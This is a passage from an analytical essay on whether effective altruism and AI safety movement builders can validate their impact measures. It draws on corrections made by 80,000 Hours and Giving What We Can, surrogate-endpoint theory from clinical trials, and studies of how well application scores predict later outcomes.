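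This requires the bias to last. If the scores had been wrong only by chance, with new errors each round, the funder would have expanded A one year and B the next. The loss per dollar stops growing once A gets all the money, but the total loss keeps rising with the budget. The example is also invented, and a funder that reads participants' work or talks to the people who hire them isn't relying on a score alone. Still, it illustrates the journalist Dylan Matthews's warning, which Wildeford quoted, about a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

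### What limits the growth

Both mechanisms meet resistance, some of it from recruits. Levitt and March note that organisations often fail to pass on their routines when new members already belong to a well-organised profession or when many people join at once. An experienced security engineer who joins an AI safety group brings her own ideas about good work and may ignore the handbook. Student groups also lose their organisers every few years, which can end a bad habit but can also make the group forget why it dropped an earlier one.

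Recruits who do other work have something to compare the handbook with. A comment on *community builders spend too much time community building*, another forum post, suggests that students often do better outreach if they are seriously involved in something else, because they can talk sincerely about their own work. They would also be better able to notice when the standard pitch is wrong.

Critics and new leaders also help. According to Levitt and March, a stable, close-knit leadership can easily reinterpret a disappointing result as a success, while new leaders tend to judge the past more harshly, and people who opposed a policy see no need to defend it. In movement building, several of the sharpest criticisms have come from insiders such as Shah, and organisations have sometimes found and fixed errors in their own figures. But criticism changes $k$ only if somebody acts on it. Levitt and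 March write that supporters of a policy are likely to treat its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

Departures can limit an error or make it harder to correct. When people who joined because of a misleading pitch leave, they stop spreading the error, and a high dropout rate gives organisers a warning within a term. But the group loses its best chance of correcting the error if the people who leave are the ones who had spotted it. Organisers can't tell which has happened from the number of departures, so they would have to ask people why they left.

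Competition corrects errors only to the extent that someone, usually a funder or an employer, judges the competitors by something close to the right outcome. If two fellowships compete for the same grants and the funder judges them by applications, the one that is better at attracting applications will win, whatever happens to its fellows afterwards. Levitt and March report modelling work in which competing organisations learned which technologies to use, and the faster learners tended to specialise in inferior ones because they committed themselves before finding out what the alternatives could do.

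Employers are the most promising candidates for that role. An AI safety organisation that gives applicants a trial task learns more from their work than from a course certificate. Suppose a programme lowers its standards and goes from 30 graduates to 60, while employers still hire the same 10. The share of graduates with jobs falls from a third to a sixth, and the programme's staff can find that out within months. The extra 30 places cost money and waste people's time, but they don't weaken the research teams.

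This protection is only as good as the employers' judgement, and Kahneman and Klein list personnel selectors among the poor performers. It also depends on the employers being independent of the programmes, because people who took the same courses may share the assumptions that needed checking. And employers choose people for work they have already decided to do, so an organisation that is wrong about which research lowers the risk from AI may hire very capable people to do the wrong research.

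## Have movement builders found and corrected errors in their own measures?

Organisations that have evaluated themselves for years and published the results provide the best test of whether errors persist. 80,000 Hours, the careers service, has done this since 2012, and Giving What We Can has repeatedly estimated how much money its pledges move. Both have found and corrected large errors in their own figures, some within months and others after years. They are probably better at finding and correcting errors than most movement builders, because only organisations that look for their errors can publish them.

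### How 80,000 Hours counted plan changes

For years the main measure at 80,000 Hours was the "significant plan change". According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff counted one when someone reported switching career paths because of 80,000 Hours and expecting to do more good as a result. So the people being counted decided both whether 80,000 Hours had caused the change and whether it was an improvement.

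80,000 Hours changed its rules for counting plan changes early on. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports 107 plan changes by December 2013, but the 2017 review, whose table starts in 2013, lists only 96 for 2013 and 2014 combined.

Staff also rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on its size and expected impact. Changing graduate programme or taking the Giving What We Can pledge would usually earn 0.1 or 1. Entering one of the careers that 80,000 Hours most recommended, such as AI safety research, earned 10. The sum of the ratings was the year's "impact-adjusted" total, which for 2017 was

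$$728 \times 0.1 + 632 \times 1 + 50 \times 10 \approx 1{,}205$$

By the end of that year, staff had come to think some changes they had rated 10 were worth 10 or even 100 times more, so they added ratings of 100 and 1,000 and recalculated earlier years. The results for 2017 depended heavily on the choice of weights.

| How 80,000 Hours counted | 2016 | 2017 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan change counts as one | 1,465 | 1,410 | −4% |
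| Ratings of 0.1, 1 and 10 | 922 | 1,205 | 31% |
| Ratings up to 1,000 | About 1,200 | About 2,400 | About 100% |

Most of the increase in the last row comes from one person's change of plan, which staff rated at 1,000. The new weights may well have been more accurate, since a few people probably do account for most of the value, but they were predictions. 80,000 Hours estimated that roughly 40% of the people behind its larger plan changes in 2017 had already started to have an impact, down from 72% the year before, because more of them were in graduate school. It was concentrating on the people it thought mattered most, and would have to wait longer to find out whether it was right.

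The old weights had also led to a bad target. At the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on large plan changes, but also to triple the impact-adjusted total within a year. These aims conflicted because a large change took about two years from a person's first contact with the website, while small ones were quick to produce. Staff dropped the target halfway through 2017 and aimed instead for 40 changes rated 10. They stopped giving workshops, put two people on one-to-one coaching and reached 50. The organisation admits in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, that it could have foreseen some of the problem by thinking harder about its measures.

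### Taking people at their word

80,000 Hours made a more serious error by accepting people's own accounts of why they had changed their plans. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the most valuable plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than it had claimed in the review. She estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on these plan changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then re-examined its records, and five changes it had rated at 100 or more failed the new standard. It calls this the most important mistake it discovered that year.

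80,000 Hours (2019) had prepared the 2018 review in December 2018 but held it back until May 2019, after hearing from some of its largest donors. The next review, prepared in November 2019 and released in April 2020, came after Cotra's follow-up, so the claims she checked stood for about a year. The habit of accepting such claims had probably lasted about six years, as long as the measure itself.

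During 2018 staff had gradually become stricter about what deserved a 10, which made the number they reported about 20% too low. When they credited themselves with speeding up someone's career, they also hadn't properly deducted the skills that person missed out on. Someone who starts a job two years early, for example, loses the skills they would have gained in those two years.

80,000 Hours spent roughly one full-time employee's year on two replacement measures. For the first, "criteria-based" plan changes, staff applied fixed rules, which made rating faster and more consistent. In 2022, for example, the rules required a new job or course, and at least a 30% chance that the person wouldn't have taken it without 80,000 Hours. For the second, "top" plan changes, staff investigated the few cases that seemed to matter most. 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 criteria-based changes and 11 top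 ones for 2020.

The top plan changes fed into estimates of "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs. One DIPY is roughly the value of a year at the height of a promising career, such as that of a postdoctoral researcher working on an important problem at a leading university. These estimates took hundreds of hours to produce and arrived years late. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours later wrote that they were very rough, because counterfactuals and response rates were hard to establish, and that staff didn't put much weight on them.

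80,000 Hours then went back to reporting fast proxies, which Koehler called "lead metrics". In the summary of its review of 2021 and 2022, it led with podcast listening, which had doubled in two years, and clicks on job advertisements, which had tripled. This was a reasonable choice for an organisation that must make decisions every month, but it brought back the problem of whether the proxies measure what they are meant to measure.

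### Two and a half years of advertisements

80,000 Hours (2025) reports spending $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. Newsletter subscribers doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later, and the marketing results on average met or exceeded staff's expectations. But in the second quarter of 2025, an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as staff wanted. 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

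Staff found an expensive error by comparing a fast measure with a slower one, and they corrected it. But they still rely on their own judgement of who is "promising", and they are judging people most of whom haven't done the work yet.

Video may be causing a similar error. By mid-2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours that year on 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. YouTube accounted for 64% of podcast engagement in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024, and staff acknowledge that viewers there may be less engaged than listeners elsewhere. If so, an hour of engagement in 2025 is worth less than an hour in 2022, and counting them equally exaggerates the growth.

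Some errors wouldn't appear in any of these measures. On a call before 2019, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person they advised published work that might contribute to dangerous technologies, and later regretted it. 80,000 Hours disclosed this in its entry for 2021–2022, at least two years after the call. This is a rare case in which the organisation learned something about the effect of its advice on the world, and the effect was possibly harmful. 80,000 Hours had also presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of someone earning money to give away, and stopped only after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

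The corrections have since become harder for outsiders to follow. 80,000 Hours stopped updating its list of mistakes in early 2023. In 2025, when it wasn't raising money, it considered publishing no review at all, then released a short one that it admitted was more positive than a fuller version would have been. Its *Organisational reviews* describes the reviews up to that point as more in-depth than later updates. Staff say they still learn from mistakes internally, and the decision about advertising supports that. But Cotra could check the 2018 figures because 80,000 Hours had made specific claims about specific people, and a sceptic can investigate much less with only a total of engagement hours.

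### What is a pledge worth?

Giving What We Can has an easier outcome to measure. A donation has a date, an amount and a recipient, so somebody can check whether it happened, whereas nobody can look up how much good a career has done. The difficulty is that a pledge lasts until retirement. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, starts by estimating the donations that an average new pledger will record over 35 years:

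$$\Omega = \sum_{t=0}^{34} D \times P(t) \times (1-\delta)^t, \qquad P(t) = c + (y_0 - c)(1-r)^t$$

$D$ is the average amount that pledgers who record donations give each year, $8,491. $P(t)$ is the share of pledgers who record any donation $t$ years after pledging. It starts at 59% ($y_0$) and falls towards a floor of 28% ($c$), closing 48% of the remaining gap each year ($r$). The discount rate, $\delta$, is 3.5% and accounts for money being more useful now than later. The total, $\Omega$, is $53,445.

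Whitfield then makes three adjustments. He multiplies by 1.14 for donations that people make but don't record, by 0.77 for the share that goes to charities he classes as highly effective, and by 0.33 for the share that people wouldn't have given without Giving What We Can:

$$53{,}445 \times 1.14 \times 0.77 \times 0.33 \approx 15{,}500$$

With unrounded figures, the result is $15,446. The average pledger gives about $100,000 over a lifetime before discounting, so Giving What We Can takes credit for less than a sixth of that amount.

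Whitfield fit the curve to only ten years of data, but more than half of $\Omega$ comes from later years. If the 28% who seem to have settled into giving start to drop out in their forties, the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, since incomes may grow.

In its evaluation for 2020–2022, Giving What We Can assumed that the average pledger's donations stay level. Its researchers had expected a decline, but in the data they had then, larger gifts from people who kept giving made up for those who stopped. With more data, Whitfield separated the two effects and set aside people who had pledged before 2013, whose giving had risen in a way that later pledgers' hadn't. Among later pledgers, those who kept giving gave stable amounts, but only about 30% were recording donations after five years. This revision alone cut the estimated value of a new pledge by about 35%.

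### From 104 to 30 to 6

In 2016 Shah quoted Giving What We Can's claim that every dollar it spent moved $104 to charity, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Its best guess was $30 for 2020–2022 and $6 for 2023–2024. These figures come from different methods, so the drop between them isn't a reliable trend. Whitfield's comparison of the last two evaluations lets readers separate changes in the world from changes in the calculation.

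| Yearly average, in 2024 dollars | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $760,000 | $2.0 million | Fact |
| New 10% pledges | About 1,200 | About 700 | Fact |
| Credited value of one new pledge | $24,000 | $15,000 | Method |
| Credited donations from people without a pledge | $7.0 million | $3.5 million | Method |
| Money moved per dollar spent | $30 | $6 | Both, mostly fact |

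If costs had stayed at their earlier level, the 2023–2024 figure would have been about $17. Some of Giving What We Can's extra spending was a one-off cost of leaving its parent organisation, and some was investment in growth that may pay off later. So Giving What We Can did become less cost-effective, at least for a while, but it had also been too optimistic before.

Whitfield's team corrected the estimate for donors without a pledge after contacting the ten largest and getting more replies than the previous evaluation had. These donors said that Giving What We Can had hardly influenced how much they gave, so the team excluded everyone who had given at least $140,000 in a year. That removed about $20 million, or 45% of the donations in this category. The earlier evaluation had excluded only about $5 million, and Whitfield thinks it probably overestimated this part of Giving What We Can's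 impact.

Another survey shows how misleading a low response rate can be. About 65% of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations that year, though they may have given without recording it. Giving What We Can asked a sample of them, but only a tenth replied, and slightly over half of those said they had donated. It then followed up with people who hadn't answered. Nobody who gave a usable figure had donated to a highly effective charity, although two others said they had donated but didn't give an amount. If the rest of the non-respondents are similar, only about 5% of those with no recorded donations gave, and about 40% of all these pledgers did. The true figure could be higher, because people who give but don't credit Giving What We Can may be the least likely to answer its emails.

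The records could also overstate giving. A pledger could enter a monthly donation once, and the system would keep counting it after the person stopped giving. About a fifth of recorded pledge donations were of this kind. Giving What We Can now counts them only if the pledger has confirmed them in the past year. Whitfield estimates that applying this rule to past data could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more, though a higher adjustment for unrecorded giving should offset some of that.

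The least certain number is the 0.33, which relies mainly on donors' guesses about what they would have given if they had never come across Giving What We Can. Whitfield considers this fundamentally hard to judge. His conservative alternative, 0.26, relies on the same kind of guess. If the true share were 0.16, a pledge would be worth half as much.

Even so, the organisation has used these evaluations to make decisions. It concluded from the 2020–2022 evaluation that pledges produced most of its value, so it concentrated on them from 2024. New pledges rose from about 600 in 2023 to about 900 in 2024. At the time it was overestimating each pledge's value by more than half. The strategy makes sense even after the correction, because pledges still account for about three quarters of the organisation's impact, but Whitfield now recommends considering more work on keeping existing pledgers.

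### Is effective altruism growing or dying?

In its 2026 progress report, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave figures for growth across its "engagement funnel", the stages by which people become more involved. It wrote that it had largely moved beyond stories about the "death" of effective altruism. Harri Besceli, who worked at CEA from 2016 to 2021 and again from 2025 to March 2026, replied in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that the movement is dying.

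CEA counted participation, while Besceli worried mainly about whether members still ask open questions and whether experienced people want to belong. Both could be right, because a movement can attract more newcomers every year while losing its most thoughtful members.

Besceli's evidence of decline is thin. It includes a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% called effective altruism an ideology, and the observation that none of the long-standing members Besceli knows belongs to a local group. A commenter who has long been involved replied that such people still work on important problems, donate, and discuss how to do good with friends and colleagues. Another commenter cited the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. That gives Besceli some support, but the current chief executive arrived only in February 2024 and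 the growth strategy came months later, so the survey can't measure the strategy's effects.

CEA's head of growth replied that ideas help nobody unless people act on them, and that the organisation needs metrics, however imperfect, to see whether people do. The head of growth also asked critics for evidence that growth is harming the community. The request is fair, but CEA is much better placed than its critics to collect that evidence.

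From 2018 to 2021, Besceli managed CEA's grants to local groups and judged them mainly by cases in which a member had gone on to a potentially valuable job. Besceli's post says this was a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice, and they could hardly keep an open mind about the best job for someone if their own funding depended on the answer. Besceli can't tell how much harm this did, but it suggests that organisers can distort measures late in the chain of impact as well as early ones, and that counting jobs instead of sign-ups doesn't solve the problem.

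### What set off the corrections

| Error | How long it lasted | What exposed it | What the correction relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' target for the weighted total | About six months | Staff saw that it conflicted with their main aim | Another proxy |
| Credit for career changes | Probably about six years | A funder questioned people again | More detailed self-reports |
| Value of paid advertisements | Up to two and a half years | Staff analysed which users came from them | Another proxy |
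| Assumption that pledgers' giving stays level | Until the next evaluation | More years of donation records | Recorded donations |
| Influence on the largest donors without a pledge | Until the next evaluation | A better response to a survey | Self-reports |

These cases count against the strong version of the claim that errors persist. In the earlier model, $k$ is clearly above zero, though the corrections were irregular and some took years. Most corrections required new information about people the organisation had already counted.

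Only the correction about pledgers' giving relied on the outcome the organisation was trying to change, and that outcome was only money reaching charities. Evidence that the money helps anyone has to come from the charities themselves, and for bednets that evidence is good. In AI safety, 80,000 Hours improved its estimates of who had changed jobs because of it, but it has no comparable evidence about whether their work made AI safer.

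Checks like these also take a lot of time. Whitfield's evaluation took a research team four months, and 80,000 Hours needed a year of one person's time to rebuild its measures. A university group run by two students can't do that, so its errors are likely to last longer unless a funder pays for the follow-up.

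## Can early indicators be trusted to predict later outcomes?

The first reply to the feedback-loop argument is that movement builders needn't wait for the outcome if they know which early measures predict it. An organiser with good evidence that strong final projects lead to useful research careers could judge this month's course by its projects. But a correlation between the early measure and the outcome isn't good enough evidence. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are correlated with a higher risk of death, yet a trial reported in 1989 found that two drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

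### Drugs that improved the heartbeat

Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers, and they have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would also save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and the researchers then randomly gave the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed either that drug or a placebo. Veeva's summary of the design, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that the trial ran at 27 centres and was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial compared drug and placebo only among people whose early indicator the drug had already improved.

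In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final count of deaths for those two drugs, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
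| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also more than doubled the death rate. Watching more indicators might not have helped, because patients with and without the drugs had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks. The researchers couldn't explain how the drugs were killing people. Doctors wouldn't have discovered the problem from ordinary experience either. A cardiologist with 30 such patients would have seen, on average, two or three deaths in ten months with the drugs and one without them, and could easily have blamed the extra deaths on bad luck.

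### What a surrogate has to do

A few months before those results appeared, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict definition of a surrogate, the medical term for an early measure that stands in for the true outcome. An early measure qualifies only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome. Prentice gave two conditions for checking this. With $S$ for the early measure, $Y$ for the outcome and $W$ for the treatment, a simplified version is:

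$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S), \qquad P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$$

The condition on the right is ordinary prediction, meaning that knowing $S$ changes the odds of $Y$. The condition on the left is much harder to meet. Among people with the same $S$, those who got the treatment must do no better or worse than those who didn't, so $S$ must capture the treatment's whole effect. The heart drugs failed because they also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

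A course could fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 students finish a final project. Of those who finish, 30% later work in AI safety, compared with 10% of the rest, which makes 18 careers. The organisers then offer a cash prize for finishing, and 70 students finish. If doing the project causes the difference, there should now be 24 careers. But if keen students tend both to finish projects and to look for jobs in the field, and the extra 30 only wanted the money, there will still be 18, even though completion has risen by three quarters. Anyone who followed up the students could see that Prentice's first condition had failed, because only 21% of finishers go into the field with the prize, compared with 30% without it.

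Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Smoking records might be enough to compare two educational programmes for preventing lung cancer, but not to compare drugs meant to prevent the cancer directly. Likewise, a quiz about AI risk might be enough to compare two syllabuses, but not to compare a syllabus with a retreat, which works partly by introducing people to employers.

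It is hard to define an early measure that is neither too narrow nor too broad. Prentice discussed researchers who hoped to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers, because waiting for deaths takes too long. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that the women it includes face the same risk of death with or without screening. Counting jobs in AI safety raises a similar difficulty. The count should include nearly everyone who will contribute, such as an academic who never joins a safety organisation. But the people it includes should also contribute equally, on average, whichever programme they came from, which becomes less likely as the definition broadens.

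Molenberghs (2002) notes that these conditions are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the measures have yes-or-no values.

### Combining several early measures

If no single measure captures the whole effect, several together might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, work out how to combine them. The researcher starts with older data on people whose early and late outcomes are both known, and uses these data to build a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. The researcher then applies the formula to a new programme's participants and to a comparison group. The difference between the two average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest case it is

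$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \hat\gamma_j \left(\bar S_j^{\text{programme}} - \bar S_j^{\text{comparison}}\right)$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the weight that the older data give to early measure $j$, and each $\bar S_j$ is a group's average on that measure. For example, say that in the older data each extra point on a mentor's rating goes with a 5-point rise in the percentage who become researchers, and each finished paper with a 10-point rise. A new programme that raises ratings by 1 point and adds 0.2 papers per person would then have an estimated effect of $5 + 2 = 7$ percentage points.

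The method relies on three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: once the researcher has adjusted for people's backgrounds, who ends up in the new programme and who in the comparison group is as good as random.
- *Surrogacy*: the early measures together meet Prentice's first condition.
- *Comparability*: people with the same background and early results have the same long-term prospects in the new setting as in the older data.

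The surrogate index can save organisers several years of waiting, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the programme. Programmes that publish only their own participants' results therefore can't use it, however good their early measures are.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian scheme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the scheme and 1,040 to a control group and followed them for nine years (36 quarters). The scheme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using a formula based on data from 13,725 people in three other places.

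| Quarters of early data | Effect seen so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index | Nine-year effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last would have overestimated that result by more than 80%, because the benefit faded. The index allowed for the fading because employment had also changed over time in the older data.

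This is the best evidence for the reply, but the prediction task was fairly easy. The early measures were mostly employment, earnings and welfare payments, so the formula predicted employment largely from earlier employment. The first six quarters also made up a sixth of the outcome. An organiser predicting the value of someone's research from a coursework mark is relying on a measure much less like the outcome.

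The prediction also depended heavily on its assumptions. Surrogacy seemed to hold after six quarters, but comparability failed its test, because people in Riverside ended up with employment rates about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with similar early records. That error was too small to spoil the prediction. Without the comparability assumption, however, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

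*Estimating long term treatment effects* tested the method more broadly, on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, with less favourable results. On average, the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways in which the programmes helped. But its estimates were less noisy, with standard errors about half the size of those from the actual long-term results. That would be valuable to a programme with 30 participants, even with some bias.

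The same study found no sign that the bias was smaller when the formula predicted outcomes better in the older data. So even if coursework marks predicted past students' careers very well, an organiser can't assume that they will correctly predict how a new version of the course will affect careers.

Athey and colleagues don't think one study is enough to justify trusting surrogacy. They propose a shared library that would record, for each type of programme, the smallest set of early measures that has matched long-term effects in several places. A funder of dozens of AI safety courses and fellowships could start such a library, but would need long-term results from at least some of those programmes.

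### Sixty junior researchers

No published study seems to have followed newcomers to AI safety to see whether an early measure, such as course completion, an application score or a first paper, predicts the quality of their work several years later. The closest thing is an informal exercise in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post from early 2023. An anonymous senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since.

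Sixty of these people were junior and already motivated by AI safety when they met the researcher. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher concluded that the first impressions were about right on average but noisy. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The average change says little about whether the researcher could tell people apart. Someone who gave all 60 people a 6 at the first meeting could also be right on average. The spread is more informative, but how bad it is depends on how much the ratings varied in the first place. If they had the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, both times, the correlation between the old and new ratings would be

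$$r = 1 - \frac{1.37^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is about 0.06 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.58 if it is 1.5. The researcher didn't report $\sigma$, but said that most ratings were between 5 and 8, so the correlation may well have been low.

One person revising their own ratings is weak evidence, whatever the correlation was. The researcher reconstructed the first ratings years later, already knowing how people had turned out, and may have remembered being more perceptive than they were. The same person also gave the second ratings, so an error in their taste in research would appear in both and look like a successful prediction. On rereading the exercise, the researcher suspected that their idea of what it takes to get hired had risen. A senior researcher's first impression can also affect the career it appears to predict, for instance through a reference.

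Working with someone for longer doesn't remove the uncertainty. Beth Barnes, then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, wrote in the same post that she felt very uncertain about most of her hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current skill. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on things like how much attention she gave them.

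### Scores, rankings and hiring decisions

Student groups have done better at recording predictions in advance. McCurdy and Woodside, organisers of Yale's effective altruism group, noticed that a couple of people who had barely got into its introductory fellowship later became extremely engaged. They compared application scores with later engagement and found no correlation, so they tentatively advised other groups not to be selective if they had room for more people.

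A commenter under *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* pointed out that the group had followed only the people it admitted, which makes any score look less predictive than it is. If scores and engagement correlate at 0.4 among all applicants and a group admits the top fifth, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.2 (if both follow normal distributions). For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the group would need about 190 fellows, compared with about 50 for a correlation of 0.4. Woodside, posting as ThomasW, replied that applicants had already selected themselves by filling in a form, doing some reading and turning up to an interview, and that the scores hadn't helped narrow them down further. This fairly describes the group's experience but doesn't answer the objection, because nobody knows how engaged the rejected applicants would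 have been.

A similar analysis at the London School of Economics, *LSE EA's fellowship application scores*, found that applicants with high writing scores later engaged less. The organisers had used the written answers to assess open-mindedness and commitment, and they suggested that open-minded people might prefer reading widely to attending the group's events. A commenter's simpler explanation was that the scores may not have measured either trait.

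In both cases the later outcome was engagement with a student group, which is itself a proxy. Checking one proxy against another is useful only if the second is much closer to what matters, and engagement may not be, since a student can attend every social event without ever doing any research.

Studies of hiring have the same limitation. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* used 85 applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles to predict who would pass each stage of recruitment for a software job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of the 35 who did the trial task, eight passed. But passing is the employer's decision, not a measure of how well someone later does the job, so a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the employer's mistakes.

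The MATS fellowship is checking its own measures on a larger scale. About 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether their scores predict which of them mentors ranked. Even a strong link would show only that the test identifies people whom mentors want to work with. More relevantly, MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines whether reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans correlate with the fellows' publications after the programme. Those publications still come early in a career, but people outside MATS can read them and judge their quality.

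MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to an endorsement from a trusted colleague, and considered these far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They may be right, since they see how their hires turn out, but nobody compared their impressions with records of later performance.

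### What a validated indicator would need

To establish even a correlation between early scores and later work, an AI safety programme would have to record its scores before anyone knows the outcomes. It would have to follow people with low scores as well as high ones, including some it rejected. And people who haven't seen the scores would have to judge the work that participants do years later.

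Expert judges might agree well enough for that last step. When Anthropic built a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, it checked how often its human researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 pairs, and in those the researchers agreed 83% of the time. Such agreement would make their judgement a steadier target than one person's ratings, though they could still be wrong about what will reduce risk.

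Meeting Prentice's condition also requires evidence that the later outcome improves when a programme raises the indicator. Showing that this holds generally takes several programmes, each with a comparison group and long-term results, as in the nine trials in development economics.

Early indicators are also hard to test because so few participants account for most of the value. If most of it comes from one participant in fifty, 1,000 alumni will include only about 20 such people. Suppose that 14 of the 20 had early scores in the top half. Although that would look promising, an indicator with no predictive value would do at least as well about one time in seventeen.

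Rejecting a bad indicator is much easier than finding a good one. McCurdy and Woodside reconsidered their group's admissions policy using scores it already had. If a programme finds that a measure is unrelated even to what participants are doing a year later, it has good reason to stop optimising for it, long before it knows what would be better.

### How indicators expire

An indicator can also stop working after someone has validated it, for instance because people change their behavior when they know they are being selected on it. MATS already has a "Cheated" label for applicants who misuse AI tools on its research-taste test. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ordering. The score is part of an attempt to find people who want to work on AI safety for the right reasons, but if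 the reference ordering becomes known, an applicant with the wrong reasons can copy it.

Honest preparation can also make a test score a worse indicator of ability. If a score is the sum of ability and luck, which are unrelated and have equal standard deviations, its correlation with ability is about 0.71. Suppose that after a few years, some applicants practise on old questions and others don't. If the benefit of practice has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of ability, and is unrelated to ability or luck, the correlation falls to about 0.49. The test hasn't changed, but ability now accounts for about 24% of the variance in scores, down from 50%.

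A programme that admits only high scorers will also struggle to notice this decline, for the same reason that Yale's result was hard to interpret. Admitting a few applicants with middling scores each year would help.

The other reason is that the field itself changes, so results from different years aren't comparable. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. At the end of 2025, technical employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who can create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks over the next two to five years. These predictions could be wrong. When a reader asked how well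 MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, though its impression was that the broad types of role still made sense.

If they are even roughly right, an early indicator may be out of date by the time a programme has checked it. A programme that tests applicants' coding in 2026 and assesses their careers in 2029 will learn whether coding speed mattered for people who started work in 2026 or 2027, then apply the answer to people who start in 2030.

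The supply of newcomers also affects how well scores predict jobs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If junior jobs don't keep pace, the same score will lead to a job less often than it did in the older data. Staff could wrongly conclude that their teaching had got worse.

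Indicators that are close to the real work should stay predictive for longer, because they are harder to fake and depend less on which skills happen to be in demand. A mentor who has watched someone choose problems and recover from failed experiments knows more about them than a coding test shows. But this evidence is slow to gather and takes up mentors' time, which is already scarce. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. An organiser who has to choose between 600 applicants within days will need indicators that are quicker to collect and take less of mentors' time.

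## What do surveys taken years later show?

The second reply to the feedback-loop argument is that a funder that doesn't trust early indicators can find people who now do valuable work and ask what led them there. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran such surveys in 2020 and 2023. MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2024.

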